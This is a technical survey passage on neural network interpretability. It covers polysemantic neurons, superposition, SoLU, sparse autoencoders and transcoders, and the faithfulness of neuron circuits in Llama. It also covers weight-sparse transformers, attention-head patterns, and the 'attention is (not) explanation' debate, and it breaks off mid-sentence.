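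Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, present polysemanticity as a consequence of this rotational freedom. Their examples come from Dreyer and colleagues' study of the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, where one neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars and another to hedge mazes and toy terriers. But that layer comes after a ReLU, and Solinsky and Pakhomov acknowledge that a ReLU encourages features to line up with neurons. Rotation can therefore explain unreadable coordinates in the residual stream, but it can't fully explain unreadable neurons.

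Evidence from real models supports this explanation where it applies. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in BERT were as readable as its coordinates, and Arora and colleagues needed far fewer units when they used neurons instead of coordinates of the MLP output.

### Unfamiliar concepts and crude tests

A neuron that looks polysemantic might have a single meaning that nobody has recognised. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, call such meanings "alien features" and can't rule them out. Researchers have missed a mechanism before, in the network that used Fourier transforms for modular addition. But Elhage and colleagues think an alien feature is an unlikely explanation for a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. Each of these is easy to recognise, so a mixture of unrelated features is a simpler explanation than a hidden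 common theme. The argument is weaker for neurons whose inputs have no recognisable parts.

Whether a neuron has a single meaning also depends on what counts as one feature. If any function of the input qualified, "cat or car" would be a single feature and no neuron would be polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* instead treats a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. This definition allows for features that people don't understand. It also implies a test, since a larger network should have separate neurons for cats and cars.

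Some neurons may only look polysemantic because the test is crude. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that metrics can confuse several concepts with several senses of one word. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money would seem to respond to two concepts, although it may respond only to the word.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a GPT-2 neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30 percent most active neurons for more than one class of text. For positive and negative film reviews, the two lists of top neurons overlapped by more than 60 percent. But both classes are about films, so a neuron that responds only to text about films could be on both lists. The overlap shows that many of these neurons don't distinguish praise from complaint, but not that they have several meanings.

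### Building a model with more readable neurons

If superposition makes neurons unreadable, a network that makes it harder should have more readable neurons and perform worse. Elhage and colleagues tested this in language models with up to 50 billion parameters. They replaced the usual activation function in the MLP with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

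Each entry is multiplied by its own softmax weight, and a large value in one neuron lowers the weights of the others in the layer. A single large value, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), stays almost unchanged. A signal spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size, from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Training therefore favors putting each feature on one neuron.

On its own, SoLU made neurons seem much more readable, but models using it performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a normalisation step, called LayerNorm, after SoLU restored the performance and kept much of the gain in readability.

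To measure the gain, some of the researchers judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages that activated it strongly. A neuron passed if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 percent of neurons passed without SoLU and about 60 percent passed with it. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the shares were 33 and 42 percent, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance.

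The ordinary models' 35 percent is far above the few percent in the earlier counts because this standard is much looser. It considers only strong activations. In a later note, the team says this limitation has made it more pessimistic about the measure, especially for architectures that reward clean strong activations.

SoLU also seems to have hidden some features rather than removed them. When a feature is spread over many neurons, SoLU makes all of its activations small, but the LayerNorm can enlarge them again if no other neuron is strongly active. One researcher sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", and found that many more of the weak activations were unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and the researcher knew which examples were which, but the team thinks the effect was too large for bias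 to explain. Someone who looked only at the activations before the LayerNorm could think they understood the layer while missing much of what it carried.

Performance fell when SoLU made features spread across many neurons hard to use, and recovered when the LayerNorm made them usable again. This is circumstantial evidence for superposition in real language models. But the team first added the LayerNorm to make training easier, so it may also have improved performance for reasons unrelated to superposition.

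SoLU made some neurons much easier to study. In the early layers, researchers found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In the last layer, one neuron fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely to come next, which helps the model spell "stragglers". Some neurons also seemed to split as models grew. A smaller model had a neuron for hexadecimal numbers in general, while a larger one had neurons for particular characters, such as a hexadecimal "3".

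### Evidence from real models since 2025

Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's core hypotheses in 2026. Researchers choose the features in a toy model, but nobody has a list of a real model's features to compare with its number of neurons, so superposition is hard to confirm there. Sparse autoencoders can extract many more readable features than a layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues mainly studied a set of 4,096 features from a layer with 512 neurons. Superposition predicts this, but Heap and colleagues got similar description scores for features from random and trained networks, so readable features alone aren't proof.

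Comparing models of different sizes provides a partial test. In Dravid and colleagues' study, the share of matched neurons fell as models grew. If the number of useful features were fixed, the share of neurons with a feature of their own should have risen. Larger models may represent many more features, as the splitting neurons suggest, or many of the additional neurons may be polysemantic for other reasons. Matching neurons between models can't distinguish these possibilities.

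There is even less evidence about how often features share a neuron by accident. Lecomte and colleagues leave open whether most polysemanticity in real networks is necessary or incidental, and their experiments used only the toy model.

Recent architectures, such as the one in *Sparse Transformer*, suggest that polysemanticity is more severe in some networks than in others. Elhage and colleagues had given a reason to expect such differences. An ordinary network does the same amount of computation for every neuron, active or not, so putting two rare features on one neuron saves computation. If the network computed only the active neurons, it could split a polysemantic neuron in two with almost no extra computation.

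Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, comes close to building such a network. A small gating network selects a few neurons for each token from a very large pool, and the neurons have no nonlinearity. The largest models use less than 0.1 percent of these layers' parameters per token, yet predict text better than ordinary transformers trained with the same amount of computation.

To test whether the selection was meaningful, Schug trained a four-layer model on children's stories and looked for tokens that used similar sets of neurons. The closest matches for "dog" included other animals, and those for the name "Max" included other names, but those for "wore" seemed unrelated to it. This evidence concerns sets of neurons in a very small model. The individual neurons could still be polysemantic, because these models are also trained with cross-entropy loss, which can favour mixed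 neurons even when superposition is impossible.

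## Can a computation be traced through neurons that are hard to describe one by one?

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things can still do one identifiable job when the model works on a particular task. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B almost fully account for the choice between singular and plural verbs in simple sentences, yet the automatic descriptions of some of the most important ones don't mention grammar. A circuit is a small set of units and connections that accounts for one behaviour. Researchers had mostly looked for circuits among the features of sparse autoencoders, because they assumed that each neuron responded to too many unrelated things to be useful.

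### Sparse autoencoders and their costs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector $x$ from the model, such as the residual stream at one token, and rewrites it as a few active features:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list $f$ has many more entries than $x$, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training makes $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. If the model stores features in superposition, the SAE may be able to give each feature its own entry in $f$. A transcoder has the same form, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so it can replace the MLP.

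The first drawback is that the features never reproduce $x$ exactly, so a circuit made of them may also need the reconstruction error $x - \hat x$, which has no interpretation.

Features can also split, or one can absorb part of another. A small dictionary might have one feature for punctuation where a larger one has separate features for commas and full stops, so the features depend partly on the size of the dictionary. Absorption happens because SAEs are trained to keep few features active, which favours using one feature where two would apply. For example, if an SAE has a feature for words beginning with S and another for the word "short", training can add the "begins with S" direction to the "short" feature. The general feature then stays silent on "short", even though it otherwise looks like a detector for words beginning with S.

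Transcoders have similar problems. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues report that their transcoders broke addition into individual facts, such as that 6 + 9 ends in 5. This description is accurate in a sense, but it misses the more general method the model probably uses. Describing everything a large model computes in this way would also take an enormous number of features.

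Researchers can't usually check whether an SAE has found the units that a model uses. *Sparse Transformer* includes a test where they can, because the output of each MLP in its model is by design the sum of a few known vectors. A transcoder's features matched those vectors better than an SAE's did, with an average cosine similarity 52.6 percent higher.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features on four kinds of sentence:

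| Sentence | Verb | Altered sentence | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each kind, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. They measured the model's preference as a margin $m$, its score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form.

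To test a circuit $C$, they held all the neurons outside it at their average activations and measured the margin again. They also did the reverse, holding only the circuit's own neurons at their averages. With $M$ for the intact model, $\bar C$ for the neurons outside the circuit and $\varnothing$ for the model with every neuron at its average, the two scores are

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

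Suppose the margin is 5 in the intact model and 1 when every neuron is held at its average. If the margin is 4.6 when only the circuit works normally, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. If it is 1.2 when everything except the circuit works normally, completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.05. The best possible scores are 1 for faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 for completeness.

Both scores are necessary because a circuit can be sufficient for a task while other neurons provide a backup. Faithfulness would then be high, but so would completeness, because the model would still do well without the circuit. *Sparse Transformer* notes that faithfulness can exceed 1 if the neurons outside the circuit tend to work against the right answer.

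### Scoring neurons with RelP

There are too many possible sets of neurons to test, so Arora and colleagues scored each neuron and kept those with the highest scores. A simple score multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by the gradient, which is how fast the margin changes as the activation changes. But the gradient is only reliable for tiny changes, so the usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages it at several points between the two activations. This takes more computation, and the results can be noisy in deep networks.

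RelP, which Jafari and colleagues developed at about the same time as Arora and colleagues, instead simplifies the model around one input:

1. Run the model on a sentence and record its internal values.
2. Treat three things as constants at their recorded values: the number that each normalisation divides by, the attention weights, and the factor $\sigma(z)$ in the MLP's activation function $z\,\sigma(z)$.
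3. Halve the gradient wherever a gated MLP multiplies two hidden numbers.
4. Compute the gradient of the margin for every neuron, which takes a single backward pass through the network.
5. Multiply each gradient by the neuron's change in activation between the two sentences, and average over the training pairs.

The constants change the gradients but not the model's output on the recorded sentence. This is useful for normalisation, where doubling the input vector leaves the result the same. If each entry's score is the entry multiplied by its ordinary gradient, the scores therefore add up to zero, even if the vector determined the answer. With the divisor held constant, they add up to the output.

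The halving prevents double counting. If the two hidden numbers are $2x$ and $3x$, their product is $6x^2$. At $x = 1$ the product is 6 and its gradient is 12, so multiplying the gradient by $x$ gives 12, twice the right total.

RelP is used only to choose the neurons. Faithfulness and completeness are measured by running the original model. Because RelP treats attention weights as constants, its scores miss a neuron's effect on which tokens a later head attends to.

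### How small the circuits are

With integrated gradients, neurons had the hundredfold advantage over the coordinates of the MLP output, but circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP closed that gap, and about 200 neurons, counting a neuron once for each token where it appears, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons also did about as well as SAE features in two Gemma 2 models. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they treated the coordinates of the MLP output as neurons.

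The connections between neurons were much less compact. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. The results also come from very regular sentences, and the test sentences followed the same patterns as the training ones. Even if two hundred neurons are enough for phrases like "The secretaries near the cars", they may not be enough for verbs in ordinary prose.

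### A clear role with an unhelpful description

A small circuit can still consist of neurons that are hard to interpret. In the sentences about secretaries, the neuron with the highest score at the first noun has an automatic description about "podem", a Portuguese word for "they can". Arora and colleagues looked at its top examples and found that its negative activations mark plural subjects in English. Its positive activations are less consistent and seem to include plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. The link to grammatical number makes sense in hindsight, but a search of the descriptions for "plural" would have missed this neuron.

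The contrast is sharper in arithmetic. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose RelP scores depended on the last digit of the sum. They found at least one for each digit. One neuron's scores separated sums ending in 1 from all others almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), but its description is about the word "and" before lists. That description was based on general text, where the neuron may well do something else.

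To check for chance matches, the team repeated the search for remainders after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found strong matches only for 2 and 5, the only numbers in that range that divide 10. For 3, 7 and 9, the AUROCs were close to chance, between about 0.4 and 0.6. This is good evidence that the last-digit neurons aren't chance matches.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also used RelP on their city-to-capital task. One question was "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They scored neurons by their contribution to the five most likely next tokens and kept those responsible for at least 0.5 percent of the total, which left 257 neurons.

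They then picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | What some of the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mostly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | |
| Say a capital | 4 | the word "capital", in all four |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

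The groups match those that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had found in a different model using transcoders. The names are partly interpretation, though, since few people who didn't know the question would label a neuron for words ending in "un" as "Say Austin".

To test the groups' names, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "State", and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with the capitals of other states. The experiment doesn't confirm the role of the "State" group, which may have had no such effect because other neurons carry the same information, or because the word "state" matters little for getting from Dallas to Austin.

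A single neuron could also have a large effect. The team took a neuron whose description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals, and varied its strength from zero to twice its normal value on 50 questions like the one about Dallas. For most questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

These experiments show that the selected neurons affect the answer, but not that they are enough to produce it. The 23 neurons are only 9 percent of those that passed the threshold, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. The researchers had also excluded 12 neurons by hand because these were always active and appeared in the circuits for every dataset. Those 12 probably carry little information about Dallas in particular, but they had high scores, so leaving them out makes the circuit easier to read and less complete.

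Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs better ways to group and describe them. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automates this by sorting a circuit's neurons into groups and using a language model to summarise which inputs drive each group and which outputs the group promotes.

### Neurons inside transcoders

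If neurons work this well, transcoders may be finding some of the same units. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checked this in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They looked for "neuron features", which are transcoder features whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models, the share of neuron features rose from 6 percent in the 1-billion-parameter model to 37 percent in the 27-billion-parameter model. Because these features are active so often, they made up 58 to 83 percent of all feature activations. Early layers usually had far fewer neuron features.

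Neuron features were also far more reproducible than other features. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 94 percent of the neuron features had a close match in a transcoder trained from a different random seed, compared with about 9 percent of the others. With a million features, the figures were 91 percent and about 1 percent. More than half of the matched features in the largest transcoder were not neuron features, so the paper goes a little too far in concluding that neuron features may be the only consistent structure that transcoders learn from the MLP.

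The researchers then tried replacing the MLP in Gemma 3 4B with only its most active neurons at each token. This worked badly until they trained one additional matrix to correct the output. With that matrix, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders, although the transcoders reproduced the MLP's output more accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to matter little to the model's predictions.

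The neurons are still not monosemantic. In an automatic test of readability, they did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range. Transcoders were also much better at representing specific phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the unit that best detected the phrase and checked whether the example that activated it most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6 percent of phrases with transcoder features, and for almost none with neurons. Neurons seem well suited to tracing computations in later layers, while transcoders may still be better for early layers and very specific concepts.

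### Training a model to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the model instead of the method for finding circuits. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes training less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

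The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find a circuit, they trained an on/off switch for every unit, to remove as many units as possible while keeping task error low. They fixed each removed unit at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

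The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit keeps track of nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This was a demanding test of the account because the researchers hadn't used the error to find the circuit.

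Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In the circuits for harder tasks, neurons and other units still had several roles. The team chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit.

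*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can also be interpreted one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

### Circuits that give the right answer in the wrong way

A small circuit that gets the right answers may not be what the model uses. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication of Gao and colleagues' work, mostly confirmed that weight-sparse models have smaller circuits, but found several problems with how the circuits were extracted.

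In one experiment, the search looked for a circuit that would perform a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 units. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsensical task needed a larger circuit, but the search can evidently assemble a circuit for something the model never learned to do.

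Another experiment used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". In the sentences used to find the circuits, one name was always a man's and the other a woman's, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. This shortcut fails when both names have the same gender. The full model chose correctly in 81 percent of these cases, so it wasn't relying on the shortcut. Many of the extracted circuits, however, were almost always wrong.

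The replication replaced removed units with zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. The replication's author suspects that averages might have given more faithful circuits. The results are evidence against the extraction method, but not against training with sparse weights.

They also give a reason to question whether the neuron circuits in Llama are complete. In a comment on the replication, another researcher suspected that recent work on neurons has a similar problem, but hadn't checked. Holding thousands of units at their averages can make the effects of important units cancel out, so a circuit can appear complete without them. RelP is probably less vulnerable, because it scores neurons one at a time rather than searching for a combination that gives the right answer. As a stronger test, the researcher proposed ablating many different subsets of the neurons outside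 the circuit. If those neurons don't matter, the answer should stay the same whichever subset is ablated.

### Grouping neurons by their contributions

Arora and colleagues sorted the Dallas neurons by reading their descriptions. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) presents CODEC, a method for image networks that groups channels by their effect on the output.

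The method first calculates each channel's contribution to the score of the network's top-scoring class. This is roughly the channel's activation times its effect on the score per unit of activation. A channel with an activation of 3 that lowers the score by 0.5 per unit contributes −1.5, so a very active channel can have a negative contribution. The method uses integrated gradients to make these estimates more accurate. It then trains a sparse autoencoder on the contributions instead of the activations. Each resulting feature, which the paper calls a mode, is a set of channels that tend to contribute together.

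On ResNet-50, the modes corresponded to image classes better than single channels did, and better than modes found from activations, especially in the middle layers. The autoencoder hadn't seen the class labels, although the researchers used them afterwards to match modes to classes. Removing the 2 percent of channels most prominent in the two modes that best matched black widow spiders greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left accuracy on others mostly unchanged. Keeping only those channels left a network that could recognise little except black widows.

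A mode can pick out parts rather than a whole object. Two modes associated with violins picked out features such as shiny wood and hands, including in images of other classes. The Dallas circuit is similar in that groups of neurons seem to handle separate steps.

Melander and colleagues also tried CODEC on a vision transformer. CODEC's modes again worked better than modes based on activations, but ablating them was less effective than in convolutional networks. For language models, they have so far studied only how the method scales, so it is unclear whether CODEC could find the groups in a circuit like the one for Dallas.

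## What do attention weights show, and what do they leave out?

Attention weights are easier to read than neurons because each weight is a share of a head's attention and belongs to a known pair of tokens. If a head gives "dog" a weight of 0.7 when updating the vector for "it", a diagram can show this as a thick line between the two words. There are also far fewer heads than neurons, with 144 heads and 36,864 neurons in the base version of BERT.

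### Heads with a recognisable pattern

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens through BERT and looked at where each attention head put its weight. BERT processes a whole passage at once, so a token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. On average, four heads gave more than half of their weight to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one. Some heads in the lower layers spread their weight so widely that they usually gave no single word more than 10 percent.

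The team then tested individual heads on grammar. For each word, they took the other word with the largest weight as the head's prediction, and compared these predictions with grammatical relations that people had marked in newspaper sentences. As a baseline for each relation, they always predicted the word at whichever fixed distance worked best, such as the next word.

| Relation | Best head | Fixed distance |
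|---|---|---|
| "the" and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb and its direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Verb and its subject | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun and another noun that modifies it | 70.4% | 70.2% |

Always guessing the next word does as well on noun pairs as the best head, so the head's 70 percent accuracy doesn't show that it specializes in compound nouns. The gaps of more than 40 points for determiners, direct objects and prepositions are stronger evidence of specialized heads. Choosing the best of 144 heads for each relation inflates the scores a little, but not enough to explain gaps that large. No head was good at grammar in general. The best one found 34.5 percent of all relations, compared with 26.3 percent for the baseline.

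Another head often linked a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention of the same one. It was right 65 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for matching mentions by their main word and 69 percent for a system of hand-written rules.

Clark and colleagues also trained a probe that combined the attention weights of all the heads with word vectors from another model. For 77 percent of words, the probe identified the word that each depends on grammatically. The same probe did much worse on a BERT whose parameters were random except for its word and position vectors, so BERT's training accounts for much of the result. As with any probe, the result doesn't show that the model uses this grammatical information.

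Induction heads attend to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token. If a text contains "the cat sat on the mat" and later "the cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat" and makes "sat" more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) writes this pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B] and argues that such heads play a large part in language models' ability to learn from their prompt. The pattern also works for sequences that never appeared in training, because it depends only on the repetition.

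The usual mechanism needs two layers. A head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and writes information about it into the residual stream, so the vector for "sat" now contains the information that "cat" came before it. In a later layer, the second "cat" produces a query that matches the key of any token preceded by "cat", so the head there attends to "sat". Someone who looked only at the later head's attention weights would see that it attends to "sat", but not that this depends on what the earlier head wrote.

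*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models rely on induction heads. The task was to predict made-up token sequences whose structure the models could learn only from the prompt. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads did little or no damage, so the loss wasn't just a side effect of removing heads. Induction heads therefore matter on this task, which is well suited to them, but they could matter less in ordinary prediction.

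In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how these heads form in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and found that only three of those dimensions account for the induction head. The time the head takes to form grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

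### Attention distance in image networks

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Patches have no names, but they do have positions, so researchers can measure how far away a head looks. For a head with weights $w_{ij}$ and distances $d_{ij}$ in pixels between patches $i$ and $j$, the average distance over $N$ patches is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, d_{ij}$$

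Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how far across the image each head attended, averaged over 5,000 images. In models trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images, some heads in the lowest layers attended nearby and others attended across the whole image. In the highest layers, every head attended far away. The early layers of a convolutional network can't combine information from across the whole image, because each filter covers only a small area.

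The pattern depended on the amount of training data. When Raghu and colleagues trained large vision transformers only on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images, the lower layers didn't learn to attend to nearby parts of the image, and the models were much less accurate. The researchers suggest that using local information in early layers is important for good performance, which is plausible because convolutional networks are built to do this. But training on less data changes many other things in a network, so the comparison can't show that the lack of local attention heads caused the lower accuracy.

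In the models trained on more data, the groups of first-layer heads that attended to the nearest positions produced the output most similar to that of a ResNet's early layers. The similarity fell steadily as the average attention distance grew, so attention distance reflects a difference in what the heads compute.

Average attention distance is still a crude summary. A head that splits its weight evenly between a patch 16 pixels away and one 200 pixels away has an average distance of 108 pixels, although it puts no weight on anything 108 pixels away. Two heads with the same average distance may also respond to quite different features.

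### Do large weights explain a prediction?

People have often used attention weights to explain a model's output. Before transformers became standard, many text classifiers used a recurrent network to turn each word into a vector, then one attention layer to take a weighted average of the vectors. Researchers would colour each word of a film review by its weight, and readers would take the darkest words to be the reason for the prediction.

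Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this reading in three ways in *Attention is not Explanation*. They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and the change in the output when the word is left out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDB film reviews, $\tau$ between attention and gradients was about 0.37, so the two agreed on the order of roughly two thirds of pairs, where chance would give half. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, $\tau$ was only about 0.1.

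They then shuffled the weights among the words and measured how much the output changed. The output often changed little, even when one word had held most of the weight. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the prediction stayed the same. They found such alternatives for a large share of texts.

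It's easy to see how this can happen. If $s_t$ is the score that word $t$'s vector would produce alone, the classifier's output depends on the single number

$$\sum_t w_t\, s_t$$

Suppose three words have scores of 3, 3 and −1. Attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a weighted total of 2.6, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so many different sets of weights will produce the same total.

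An exception was the task of telling from hospital notes whether a patient had diabetes. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the notes reveal the diagnosis, so attention to other words can't replace attention to those.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of how earlier layers had processed the words. They set selected weights to zero, scaled up the rest to add up to 1 again, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the vector with the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 percent of texts across four datasets, neither removal changed the predicted class, even though the models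 in this comparison usually attended to only about ten sentences or fewer.

They then removed vectors one at a time, in ranked order, until the decision changed. A good ranking should require few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random order and with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. The attention order usually required fewer removals than the random order. But in every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the texts where the gradient order required fewer removals than the attention order outnumbered those where it required more by at least 1.6 to 1.

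Both studies point to this earlier mixing as part of the problem. A recurrent network's vector for "was" can contain information about "waste", so a large weight on "was" may not mean that "was" mattered. When Serrano and Smith removed the mixing, attention ranked the vectors about as well as gradients did, or better. Jain and Wallace likewise found much closer agreement in models that processed each word separately, with a $\tau$ of about 0.65 on IMDB. Neither study used a transformer, but transformers mix information between tokens in every layer, so the weights in their later layers are probably at least as hard to trace back to individual words.

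### The reply, and what an explanation has to do

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace picked new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained attention layer would produce them. Finding other weights also doesn't make the original ones meaningless, since a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

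"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. One replaced the learned attention weights with equal weights. On two news datasets this hardly lowered the F1 score (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so these datasets are poor tests of attention, because the models barely need it. On the diabetes task the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test trained the same model from different random seeds to measure how much the weights vary from seed to seed. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot, which makes the differences that Jain and Wallace found there less striking.

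The other two tests go together. To find alternatives that a real model could produce, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a complete second model that had to match the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. They then gave its weights to a simpler model that processed each word without seeing its neighbours, and did the same with the original's weights. The simpler model's F1 scores were:

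| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The anemia task is to tell acute from chronic anemia in hospital notes, and SST consists of sentences from film reviews. The original weights were more useful than the simpler model's own weights, while the adversary's were usually much worse. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. This doesn't show that the original model's predictions depended on those words, which was Jain and Wallace's question.

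The adversary's results also partly confirmed the earlier result. On a measure of difference from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights with no overlap, it reached 0.405 on IMDB with no loss in F1. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that alternative weights exist but that the earlier search overestimated how different they can be.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "explanation" means. A faithful explanation identifies what determined the output, while a plausible one only has to make sense to a person as a reason for it. Attention weights can be plausible without being faithful. If very different weights can produce the same output, that is a problem only for the claim that the weights are faithful.

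If the goal is a faithful explanation, there may be little reason to use attention at all. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants to know which input words mattered should use saliency methods, which estimate this, for example from gradients. A saliency method takes the whole network into account, while an attention weight describes only one step of it. Saliency methods have weaknesses too, and Jain and Wallace warn against treating their own gradient scores as the truth.

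Attention may not be very useful as a plausible explanation either. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether attention increases people's trust in a model and their willingness to rely on it. They used only tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance, which should have favoured attention, and still concluded that it doesn't work as an explanation. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, predicted that the debate would not end soon.

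### A large weight on a short vector

The dispute treated the weight as the quantity of interest, but a head's output also depends on the vectors that it multiplies by the weights. For token $i$, leaving out constant terms, the output is

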